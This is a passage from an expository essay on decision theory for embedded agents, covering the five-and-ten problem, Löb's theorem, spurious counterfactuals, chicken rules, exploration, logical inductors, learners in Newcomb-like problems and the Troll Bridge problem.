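So while he deliberates, he can't have a probability for his wife's worrying either. Spohn derived this consequence and accepts it. Hájek also finds it odd that someone who had a probability for an act last week should lose it when he starts to deliberate, without having learned anything, and regain it when he finishes. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that some of the disagreement may be verbal, because the two sides use words such as "belief" and "prediction" differently.

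Neither view gives the agent with the two bills a way to evaluate taking the $10. If Levi and Spohn are right, P(takes $10) doesn't exist, so the ratio is still undefined. If they are wrong, P(takes $10) may be zero, which also leaves the ratio undefined. Either way, the agent needs another source for its conditional probabilities. Levi's weak thesis implies that an agent certain of taking the $5 has no other option, and so isn't choosing badly. Hájek objects that someone certain of ordering red wine can still order white. The disagreement matters most when the agent has become certain of the wrong act, because it then has the most to gain from considering the other one.

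### Taking conditional probability as basic

Spohn recommends Peter Fishburn's type of model, which gives each act its own probability distribution over consequences and has no distribution over the acts. More generally, one can treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* surveys both approaches. Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the ratio isn't an adequate analysis, partly because things with probability zero can be possible. For example, if we pick a point at random on a line from 0 to 1, the probability of picking exactly 0.3 is zero. But given that we picked 0.3, the point is certainly in the left half, even though the ratio is undefined.

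A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, assigns a number directly to each pair of statements, "B given A". For a fixed A that isn't contradictory, the numbers behave like ordinary probabilities, and A itself gets 1. The numbers for different conditions must also fit together, so that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If P(A) is positive, we can divide by it and recover the ratio. If P(A) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 × P(B | A), which is true whatever P(B | A) is. The equation therefore allows the agent to believe either that it would certainly get $10 if it took the $10 or that it would certainly get nothing.

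*Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* (Pruss 2015) argues that this freedom is quite general. There is usually more than one way to extend ordinary probabilities to a Popper function. The probabilities conditional on events of probability zero have no logical connection with the rest, so one can take them from one Popper function and all the others from a second. Two coherent agents that are certain to take the $5, and so never see the $10 taken, could therefore agree about everything that has an ordinary probability and still disagree about what the $10 would bring.

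So Popper functions allow the agent to have an opinion about the $10 but don't determine what that opinion should be. A person would reason that a bill doesn't lose its value just because someone unexpectedly picks it up. But that is a judgement about what would happen if they took the bill, so they would be using a counterfactual to fill in the conditional probability.

### Why a little uncertainty isn't enough

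Even a program that knows its code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. If no real agent is completely certain of what it will do, every act has some positive probability and the ratio is defined. Its value then depends on what would make the agent take an act it is unlikely to take.

An example is the agent from the betting arguments that would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the damaged agent would also be insane, with many other bad consequences. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10. A cosmic ray damages the agent once in a million trips, which always sends it right and also makes it do things that cost 100. The conditional expectations are

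left: 5

right: 10 − 100 = −90

so an agent following EDT goes left, although the right path is better. If it goes left for this reason, it has made a mistake. As in the smoking lesion, a common cause, here the damage, has confounded the comparison. An intervention leaves the chance of damage at one in a million for both paths, so the counterfactual expectations are

left: 5 − 0.000001 × 100 = 4.9999

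right: 10 − 0.000001 × 100 = 9.9999

Experience wouldn't correct the agent, since it would turn right only about once in a million trips and would observe a disaster every time. Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent would pay a significant sum to have someone reset it after learning that it had taken the better act. They conclude that undefined probabilities are only part of the problem, because even defined conditional probabilities may reflect what could cause the agent to act in a certain way, which has no bearing on what the act would bring about.

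The tickle defence doesn't help here. If the agent could check its circuits and find them undamaged, going right would no longer be evidence of damage. But an undamaged agent never goes right, so the probability of going right would be zero and the expectation conditional on going right would again be undefined. The agent needs a reason for the unlikely act, such as a random trial, that is unrelated to anything else it cares about.

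Demski and Garrabrant call this sort of error a spurious counterfactual. The agent wrongly believes that an act would turn out badly, so it avoids the act and never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. In the cosmic-ray case, −90 is an accurate prediction of what will happen when the agent goes right, but the wrong value for what would happen if the agent went right in its current state.

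### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also fall into this error by pure logic, without random damage or misleading experience. The five-and-ten problem uses the same two bills, but the agent now chooses by proving theorems about itself. Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two short programs. The agent is called A() and the universe U(), and each program has access to the other's code and its own. In plain English, the agent's program is:

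1. For a fixed time, look for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
2. If you find a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

The universe's program returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5, so the agent gets whichever bill it takes.

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If its search for a proof is long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $5 isn't better.

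The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs, as ordinary arithmetic can. Suppose such a system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove P itself. If □P means "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every P in a sound system, yet the system can prove this only for the P it can also prove. For example, if the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and so would not be sound.

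The proof of the theorem uses a self-referring sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, since it is equivalent to S. The system can also check the proof of S, and so prove that S is provable. Combining the two, it can prove P.
2. So if S is provable, P is provable, and the system can itself carry out the reasoning that shows this.
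3. By assumption, the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. So it can prove that if S is provable, then P is true.
4. But that is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S.
5. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and from this and step 3 it can prove P.

### How the agent proves that the $10 is worthless

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The first half is obviously true, and the second half looks false. In formal logic, though, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false.

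1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search will find a proof of P. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x is greater than y, and the agent returns 5.
3. Since A() = 5, the universe also returns 5. This makes the first half of P true.
4. Since A() = 5, it is false that A() = 10. The second half of P is a conditional with a false "if" part, so it is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The argument so far has used only the code of the two programs, which the agent can read, so the agent's formal system can prove this too.
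6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The agent has limited time to search for proofs, so "provable" here means "provable within that time". The argument works if the time limit is long enough.

Every step of this reasoning is valid and the conclusion is true, though the reasoning seems circular. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and that conditional is true, in the logical sense, only because the agent doesn't take the $10. By reading the universe's code, the agent can also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. The two conditionals don't contradict each other, since together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is correct. The mistake is in the agent's second instruction, which uses a logical conditional as information about what an act would bring about.

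A longer search makes things worse, because an agent that gives up early may find no proof and take the $10 by default, while an agent with more time finds the proof of P. It will also find the proof that taking the $10 yields $10, but it has no instruction to weigh one proof against another. More searching won't refute P, since P is true.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the agent's code is slightly unfair, since finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both acts yield and then takes the better one. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value. But the spurious proof can also be short, and it hardly gets longer as the universe gets more complicated. If we replace the universe's program with one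 that returns the same results by a long and obscure calculation, a legitimate proof has to work through that calculation. The spurious proof can bypass it, so the agent may find the spurious proof first and take the $5.

### Being 95% sure

Doubt about the situation doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that it is in the five-and-ten problem. In the other 5% of cases, the bills are part of a trick, so that taking the $5 brings nothing and taking the $10 brings $10. The agent looks for proofs of what each act yields in the five-and-ten problem and then averages over the two possibilities. If it has the spurious proof, its figures are

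take the $5: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = 4.75

take the $10: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.50

so it takes the $5. This is all that the Löbian argument needs. If the spurious sentence is provable, the agent takes the $5, which makes the sentence true, so the sentence is provable. The doubt would help only if the stakes in the unlikely case were much larger. The $10 would have to be worth over $95 more than the $5 there to outweigh the false loss of $5 in the likely case.

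People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may find it strange to imagine taking the $5, and may even think "I'd have to be blind!" Demski and Garrabrant point out that this absurd prediction is harmless because it concerns the worse act, whereas the formal agent makes an absurd prediction about the better act and so never takes it. They conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody yet understands well enough to program.

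### Supposing the impossible

The agent in the five-and-ten problem needs to know what it would get if it took the $10, even though its code implies that it won't. FDT faces the same difficulty, because supposing that a fixed program returns a different output from the one it does means supposing a contradiction. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and Demski and Garrabrant call it a "counterlogical" when the impossibility is logical.

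The closest-world account judges a counterfactual by the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds, and if that part is impossible, there are no such worlds. The standard view, which Stalnaker and Lewis both held, is that all counterpossibles are then true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends this view and gives a simple argument for it:

1. Whether a counterfactual is true depends only on the possible worlds where its "if" part holds, and on which of these are worlds where the rest holds.
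2. If the "if" part is impossible, there are no worlds of either sort. So all counterpossibles have the same truth value.
3. "If A were so, A would be so" is true for every A, including impossible ones.
4. So all counterpossibles are true.

On the standard view, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. The usual objection is that some of them seem plainly false. Daniel Nolan's example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which mathematicians have since proved impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared, but on the standard view both counterfactuals are true.

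Nolan and others therefore add impossible worlds, such as worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, and ask which of them is closest. Williamson thinks this would undermine ordinary mathematics. To show that there is no largest prime, we can reason that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime, because none of the primes up to p divides it, and composite, because it is larger than p. This is a contradiction. Mathematicians accept this counterpossible without checking whether the usual conclusions still follow in the closest impossible world. If they needn't follow there, the proof has a gap.

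Williamson explains the Hobbes example as a side effect of how we judge conditionals. We suppose the "if" part, ask whether the rest then seems right, and accept or reject the conditional accordingly. This usually works, but he thinks it misleads us when the supposition is impossible.

An agent can't use Williamson's view to make decisions, even if he is right about what these sentences mean in English. His view makes both "if the agent took the $10, it would get $10" and "if the agent took the $10, it would get nothing" true. In Gibbard and Harper's formula for CDT, an agent that knows all this gives every such counterfactual a probability of 1. If the possible outcomes are $0, $5 and $10, the value of taking the $10 is 0 + 5 + 10 = 15, compared with 5 for taking the $5, which is what the agent actually does. The formula favors the right bill only by accident, because an agent that was going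 to take the $10 would give the $5 a value of 15 by the same sum, and would prefer it. Adding a $100 fine to the possible outcomes would lower the value of the untaken act to −85, whichever act it was.

Taking conditional probability as basic doesn't help either. Williamson points out that P(C | A) should be 1 whenever A implies C, and a contradiction implies everything. So if A is contradictory, C and not-C both have a conditional probability of 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. The Popper functions above left the agent free to choose a value for the $10, but if A() = 10 is a contradiction, no value is consistent with the rules of probability.

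Williamson denies that the standard view makes counterpossibles uninformative. Suppose someone isn't sure whether Plato and Socrates were the same person, and a reliable source tells them that if Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5. The listener can infer that Plato wasn't Socrates. Similarly, the agent can infer from its proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing", together with the universe's code, that it won't take the $10. But the agent wanted to learn about the bill, not about its own choice.

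The everyday method that Williamson distrusts seems to give the agent what it needs. To judge what would happen if the agent took the $10, we imagine it taking the bill and work out what the universe's program would then return, which is $10. The method works here because we ignore how the agent's code could have produced that choice, just as we ignore geometry when we imagine Hobbes in his study. If we include the code, we get a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction.

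We can easily leave the code out because we are looking at the problem from outside. We wrote the universe as a program that calls A(), so we can replace that call with another agent or the number 10. Demski and Garrabrant argue that dividing the world into the agent and everything else is most of the difficulty, and that an agent inside the world has to do it for itself. If the universe also contains a second copy of the agent, or a predictor that has studied its code, it is unclear whether to imagine these changing along with the agent's choice. This question divides CDT from FDT in Newcomb's problem.

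Without a general rule for what to leave out, a designer can try to stop the agent from proving in advance which act it will take. One way to do this is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any act that it proves it won't take.

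## Forcing every act to be tried

To give the five-and-ten agent a chicken rule, its designer puts a new instruction ahead of the others. The agent first looks for a proof that A() isn't 5 or that A() isn't 10, and if it finds one, it immediately returns the number that the proof ruled out. This blocks the spurious sentence P, "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0":

1. Suppose P is provable.
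2. The agent can also prove, from the universe's code, that if A() = 10 then U() = 10.
3. U() can't be both 0 and 10, so the agent can prove that A() isn't 10.
4. The new instruction then makes it return 10, and the universe returns 10 as well.
5. So the second half of P is false.

The earlier argument needed a proof that P is true if it is provable. With the new instruction, P would be false if it were provable, so a formal system that proves only truths can't prove it. The same is true of every other sentence that ranks the $5 above the $10. The agent finds no such proof and takes the $10, provided its first search is long enough to cover steps 2 and 3.

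If the agent's logic is sound, it never finds a proof that triggers the rule, so the rule works without ever being applied. But the agent loses some self-knowledge. It can't prove which bill it will take, although an observer who trusts its logic easily can.

### From proof to chance

Similar rules exist for agents that work with probabilities. In the forum post *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski arranges four devices in a series, each of which makes the agent take an act it would otherwise avoid. Here ε is a small number such as 0.01.

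| The agent takes act *a* if | What this secures |
|---|---|
| it proves that it won't take *a* | It can reason about *a* without contradiction |
| its probability of taking *a* is zero | The expectation conditional on *a* is always defined |
| its probability of taking *a* is below ε | It has some experience of *a* |
| a random device picks *a*, with probability ε | It has some experience of *a*, at times set from outside |

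The first two devices are equivalent if the agent gives probability zero to exactly those statements it can disprove. Neither gives the agent any experience of the act, and the cosmic-ray example showed that a conditional expectation can be defined and still mislead the agent. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 forum post that argues against built-in trials, adds that dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. Suppose the agent's probability for taking an act and getting a certain outcome is off by 0.001. The agent divides that probability by the probability of the act to find the probability of the outcome given the act. The error becomes 0.002 if the act has probability 0.5, but 0.1 if it has probability 0.01.

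The third device limits this problem. An agent whose probabilities match its actual habits can't neglect an act indefinitely, because its probability of taking the act would fall below ε and the rule would then make it take the act. Demski regards this as very close to random exploration, with the agent's own uncertainty replacing an external source of randomness.

The two can have different results when someone else predicts the agent. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, and tends to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. Each time it does so, it becomes more confident that it will do so again. Once its probability of taking both boxes falls below ε, the third device makes it take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The agent then has no more full boxes to learn from, so that probability doesn't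 change and the box stays empty. An agent that took both boxes at random once in a hundred rounds would lose the million on at most those rounds.

### Why the agent mustn't see a trial coming

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why trials have to surprise the agent. If it can tell that a round isn't a trial, it again assigns probability zero to every act it doesn't favor, and the old problems return. It may also treat trials as a separate kind of situation and fail to apply what it learns from them to ordinary rounds. Suppose an agent believes that the second lever pays 8 on trial rounds but would cost it 100 on ordinary ones. Nothing it observes will contradict this, because it pulls the second lever only on trial rounds.

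Even without randomness, a program can take actions it didn't expect if it can't fully predict its own calculations. Work on this question often uses logical inductors, which estimate mathematical facts, including a program's future output, before anyone has computed them. A logical inductor works like a betting market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a given statement is true, and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders that bet well grow richer and gain influence over later prices. The prices improve until no efficient betting strategy can reliably make money from them.

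Such a market can still be wrong about an act the agent doesn't take. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant imagines a trader that starts with most of the wealth and bets that the $10 bill, if taken, will bring nothing. These bets make the $10 look worthless, so the agent takes the $5. That voids the bets, so the trader gets its stake back and can do the same in the next round. But if the agent sometimes takes the $10 at random, the trader loses money each time, until it is too poor to affect the price. The agent then takes the $10 on nearly every round in which it isn't choosing at random.

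The market can also supply the randomness. For each round, let S be the sentence "the market gives S a probability below 0.01", and let the agent hold a trial whenever S is true. If the market regularly priced such sentences clearly below 0.01, they would be true, and traders would profit by buying them. If it priced them clearly above 0.01, they would be false, and traders would profit by selling. The price therefore stays close to 0.01, and the market can't predict which rounds will be trials.

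### What trials teach in Newcomb's problem

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem round after round. The predictor knows which act the agent currently favors. On 1% of rounds, a random device makes the agent take the other act. What the agent observes depends on whether the predictor can also foresee the device:

| Usual act | Predictor foresees trials | Payoff from one box | Payoff from both boxes |
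|---|---|---|---|
| One box | No | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | No | $0 | $1,000 |
| One box | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor can't foresee the trials, an agent that usually takes one box finds that taking both brings $1,000 more, so it switches. The predictor notices the change of policy and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent now earns $1,000 on ordinary rounds and nothing when it tries one box, which seems to confirm that it was right to switch. Without the trials, it might have gone on earning $1,000,000 a round. If the predictor does foresee the trials, the agent finds that taking one box brings $999,000 more than taking both, whichever it usually does.

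The trials are accurate, but they show only what happens when the agent takes an act that nobody expected. *Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 forum post, identifies this limitation as the main problem with learning counterfactuals this way. A random device cuts the link between the act and the forecast, just as it cut the link between the barometer's needle and the air pressure. In the smoking lesion, cutting such a link removed a misleading correlation. In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT disagree about whether the correlation is misleading, and trials that the predictor can't foresee settle the question in CDT's favor without any argument. An agent meant to follow EDT will take both boxes if it learns its conditional expectations from these trials.

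The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. Garrabrant describes an agent that starts out cooperating and occasionally defects at random. The opponent doesn't predict these defections and cooperates anyway, so the agent gets a higher payoff when it defects and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection, and the agent loses the benefit of mutual cooperation.

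In a more familiar example from Demski and Garrabrant, an applicant for a security guard job has to convince an interviewer, who is an excellent judge of character, that they would never steal. An applicant who steals only in random trials may still get the job, because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or sees no point in punishing an anomaly. The applicant then concludes from these trials that stealing is worthwhile. But if they adopt stealing as a policy, the interviewer will see that they can't be trusted.

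### Where learners can settle

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) ask how ordinary learning programs behave in such situations. Their motivating case is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which it has chosen, the trial may well favor careful driving. But once many careful self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they always give way, drivers cut in front of them, which makes careful driving slower and reduces its safety benefit. Researchers and journalists have already reported this kind of bullying.

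Bell and colleagues study programs that keep an estimate of each act's value, mostly take the act with the highest estimate, and update their estimates from experience. The reward may depend on the program's policy, meaning its probabilities for the various acts, as well as on the act it takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small prize is 5 and the large one is 10, and the opaque box is full with the same probability p that the program takes one box. The expected rewards are

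one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But whatever p is, taking both looks better by 5.

A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would do better on any given round by taking both. The only ratifiable policy here is always to take both, which earns 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the acts with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If it settled on any other, its estimates would eventually show that some act was better, and it would change its policy.

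This result depends on exploration. If a learner's estimates are accurate only for acts it keeps taking, the proof gives a weaker condition, that the acts it takes be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, including always taking one box. So a learner can settle on the best policy in Newcomb's problem if it stops exploring, but not if it explores forever.

A ratifiable policy can be a poor one even when the best policy is also ratifiable. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, two players who follow the same policy each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable. When a learner that has settled on b tries a, the other player nearly always chooses b and the learner gets nothing. It therefore learns to stay with b, which gives it half the reward it would get by always choosing a.

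Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, if Death can foresee only the traveler's probabilities, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its favorite act except for rare trials of the other never mixes evenly, so its policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues also test softmax learners, which take better-looking acts more often and sharpen this preference over time. In a version of the problem where the best policy is to flee two-thirds of the time, softmax learners usually find that policy if they sharpen their preference slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem in which such a learner provably never settles. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors where a loss lowers the payoff ten times as much as a win raises it, and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, the learner drifts from one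 favorite move to another in longer and longer cycles.

Failing to settle can be an advantage. Suppose the predictor can't foresee trials, and a simple learner keeps one running average for each act, ignoring the forecast. In its first 100,000 rounds, it takes both boxes in 1,000 trials and one box otherwise. Taking both averages $1,001,000 and taking one averages $1,000,000, so it switches to both. The predictor foresees this choice, so the next two rounds bring only $1,000 each. That lowers the average for both boxes to about $999,000, and the learner goes back to one box. It needs about 1,000 more trials, spread over 100,000 rounds, before taking both looks better again. It therefore takes one box almost all the time and earns about $1,000,000 a round. A more sophisticated agent that knows the forecast compares the acts separately for each forecast. It finds that taking both is always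 better by $1,000, so it keeps taking both and usually earns only $1,000 a round.

Another option is to score whole policies instead of acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this, choosing the policy with the best worst-case value across the possibilities it considers. With prizes of 1 and 10, it takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is optimal. But Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the result doesn't show how an agent could learn the scores from experience.

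### Reasoning from an earlier stage

Knowing more than the predictor may also harm an agent. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, which *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits to Gary Drescher, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can run her program and find out what she has forecast. Whatever she forecast, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't run the agent's full calculation, but she can see from its design that it will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's extra computing power seems to cost it nearly a million dollars.

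A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains how an agent that thinks for less time could do better. Suppose the predictor fills the box if she can prove within an hour that the agent will take one box. An agent that stops thinking after a minute can reason that if it takes one box, she will find a short proof of this, so it takes one box and gets the million. An agent that thinks for a year can't count on this, because any proof about what it does may be too long for her to find. Random trials don't help it either, because the weaker predictor can't foresee them, and so they show the agent that taking both boxes pays more.

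*Predictable Exploration* proposes splitting the decision into two stages to keep the advantages of both deciding early and thinking for longer. First, a logical inductor that has run for only a short time chooses a policy for responding to whatever the agent works out later. The inductor then runs for much longer, and the agent applies the policy to the results. The trials happen in the first stage. The inductor can't predict them at that point, but a predictor who thinks for longer can, so the agent gets the data in the last two rows of the table and learns to take one box.

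These trials need to be of policies rather than single acts, because an agent that predictably cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma invites the other player to defect. Predictable trials of cooperation would therefore teach the agent to defect. It could instead try the policy of cooperating slightly more often than it expects the other player to. A player who foresees this has a reason to cooperate, since their cooperation makes the agent's more likely. *Predictable Exploration* acknowledges that a shrewd opponent could do even better by defecting until the agent adopts a more generous policy. The early stage must also come late enough to choose sensibly but early enough for others to predict its choice, and the post gives no rule for finding such a point.

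### Knowing that this isn't a trial

By the time the agent acts, the later stage knows what the early stage decided, including whether to hold a trial. If there was no trial, the rejected acts have probability zero again. In 2018 Nisan Stiennon proposed a test environment that isolates this difficulty. The agent receives an accurate probability distribution over trials, observations, acts and payoffs, along with an observation that may reveal whether this round is a trial. It must then state how likely each act is to bring each payoff. On most rounds the environment takes the act that is best according to these probabilities, and on a few it takes an act at random. An agent does well if it earns a lot and its probabilities for the act taken are accurate.

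Suppose the two acts are taking the $5 and taking the $10, and on some days the $10 bill is counterfeit. The observation tells the agent whether the bill is counterfeit and whether today is a trial. If the agent ignores the observation, every act has positive probability, so it can calculate all its conditional expectations, but it will take the $10 even when the bill is worthless. If it uses the observation, it might still always take the $10 on non-trial days when the bill is counterfeit, because it believes that the $5 would bring nothing. Taking the $5 then has probability zero given the observation, so neither conditioning nor experience on such days can correct the belief.

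The agent could use a figure from trial days on which the $10 was also counterfeit. That gives the right answer for two bills, because a bill is worth the same whether someone takes it by choice or at random. In Newcomb's problem, the same method can mislead. If the predictor can't foresee trials, the agent finds the million when a trial makes it take both boxes, but not when it chooses to take both. To know when it can rely on a figure from trials, the agent has to know which facts would stay the same if it chose the act deliberately, and the trials were supposed to provide that counterfactual knowledge.

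### Whether exploration is a hack

In the discussion of Stiennon's proposal, one commenter called exploration a hack and said good decisions shouldn't depend on a trembling hand. The commenter argued that an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already uncertain what it will do, since it might still find a good argument for any of its options, and that a proper theory would work with that uncertainty. Another commenter asked why, then, nearly all bandit algorithms sometimes try levers that look worse. The answer was that bandit problems have many rounds, so what an agent learns early is useful later, while in a single choice a trial only keeps the conditional expectations defined.

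The distinction is sound. An agent with one choice to make and a 1% chance of a random act loses, on average, 1% of the difference in value between its acts, and it has no later round to use what it learns. But natural uncertainty doesn't guarantee good judgement either, as the cosmic-ray example showed. Another contributor to the exchange agreed that exploration is a hack but was content to rely on it for now, because where an agent's uncertainty comes from is a separate question from what makes a counterfactual correct.

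An agent that faces a choice only once can still learn from trials that other agents have run. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* points out that a logical inductor learns mostly from trials by similar but simpler agents, whose behavior it can calculate. An agent that faces the two bills only once can simulate a slightly smaller version of itself taking the $10 at random, and see that the smaller version gets $10. The reply was that this improves what each agent learns but doesn't reduce how often it explores, because the usual design keeps running trials forever. *Musings on Exploration* objects to this mainly because some trials are fatal, and expects a capable agent to remove the trial rule from its own code.

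A commenter defending the chicken rule replied that an agent that understood the rule's purpose wouldn't remove it. As with the transparent boxes, what the agent would do in a situation that never arises affects the situation it is actually in. The agent must be disposed to defy any proof of its own choice, because otherwise it can't trust its reasoning when it has found no such proof. The commenter also thought that an agent might keep the rule but learn to set it aside in special cases, such as the Troll Bridge problem, where crossing a bridge is safe unless the agent crosses because of the rule.

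## The Troll Bridge problem

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a river, and a troll lives under the bridge. The troll knows how the agent reasons and will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. If the agent crosses for a good reason, the troll does nothing. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

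Crossing seems safe for an agent that reasons well, so such an agent should cross. Sam Eisenstat showed that several kinds of agent with a chicken rule refuse, because they become certain that the bridge would blow up if they crossed. Demski's 2019 post *Troll Bridge* is the standard account and credits Eisenstat with all its results.

### An agent that acts on proofs

Suppose the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and these axioms are inconsistent, meaning they lead to a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including "if I cross, I get 10", so an agent that relied on one would cross regardless of the facts.

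In the simplest version, the agent crosses if it can prove that crossing gives a payoff of 10, and otherwise doesn't cross. This rule contains a kind of chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it won't cross, it could also prove "if I cross, I get 10", because the "if" part would be provably false, and so it would cross.

Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose C is provable.
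2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, it must have proved "if I cross, I get 10".
3. The agent can't get both 10 and −10, so these two conditionals together prove that it doesn't cross.
4. But the agent has found the proof that makes it cross, and arithmetic can check this. So arithmetic also proves that the agent crosses.
5. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
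6. So if C is provable, C is true. Steps 1 to 5 used only the code of the agent and the troll, so the agent's own system can prove this.
7. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.
8. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent can't also prove that crossing brings 10, so it stays away.

In this version, *Troll Bridge* objects to what the agent believes about crossing, not to its refusal to cross. The agent never acts without a proof, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, although walking over a bridge has no effect on arithmetic.

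Changing what the agent does when it finds no proof doesn't help much. If it crosses by default, we can change the troll to treat that as a bad reason to cross too, and Demski expects a similar argument to work.

### Reasoning backwards from the act

Eisenstat's example originally had no troll. It was a reply to Scott Garrabrant, who had informally conjectured that the lengths of proofs could identify what would happen if an agent acted differently. Roughly, he proposed that if "A implies B" has a short proof, and "A implies not-B" has only much longer proofs or none, then B would happen if A were true.

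*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses payoffs of 10 for success, 0 for failure and 5 for the safe act. Arithmetic proves that the risky act would bring 0 and doesn't prove that it would bring 10, so the conjecture gives the wrong answer. If the agent's search has a limit, arithmetic can prove both conditionals. The misleading one, with payoff 0, still has a short proof, but any proof of the one with payoff 10 must go beyond the agent's limit, for example by working through its whole search. Eisenstat found another counterexample to the revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*.

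*A Counterexample* places the mistake in step 2 above, where the argument moves from the act to the proof that must have caused it. This step is logically valid but "causally backwards". When we intervene on a barometer's needle, we stop treating its position as evidence about the pressure. An agent that imagines crossing should likewise stop inferring what would have made it cross, but there is no accepted way to cut that link when it is logical.

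Demski compares this mistake with the one that EDT seems to make about smoking:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | The lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Act that the fault encourages | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault leads to | Cancer | An explosion |
| What the agent concludes | Smoking is bad news | Crossing is bad news |

In both cases, the agent adds the act to what it knows and works out what follows. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he finds the usual set-up of the smoking lesion problem unsatisfactory. The tickle defence relies on smokers being able to check their own urges. It is harder to use in Troll Bridge because the agent would need to prove that its own logic is consistent, which a consistent agent can't do.

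### Refusing at any odds

An agent that weighs risks doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe, so we might expect it to do better. Demski's second version gives the agent probabilities that "respect logic". In a later discussion, he explains that this can mean giving probability 1 to everything the agent can prove, or probability 0 to everything it can disprove. These definitions are equivalent if the agent's logic is consistent. If it isn't, the agent can both prove and disprove every statement, so it would give everything probability 1 under the first definition and 0 under the second.

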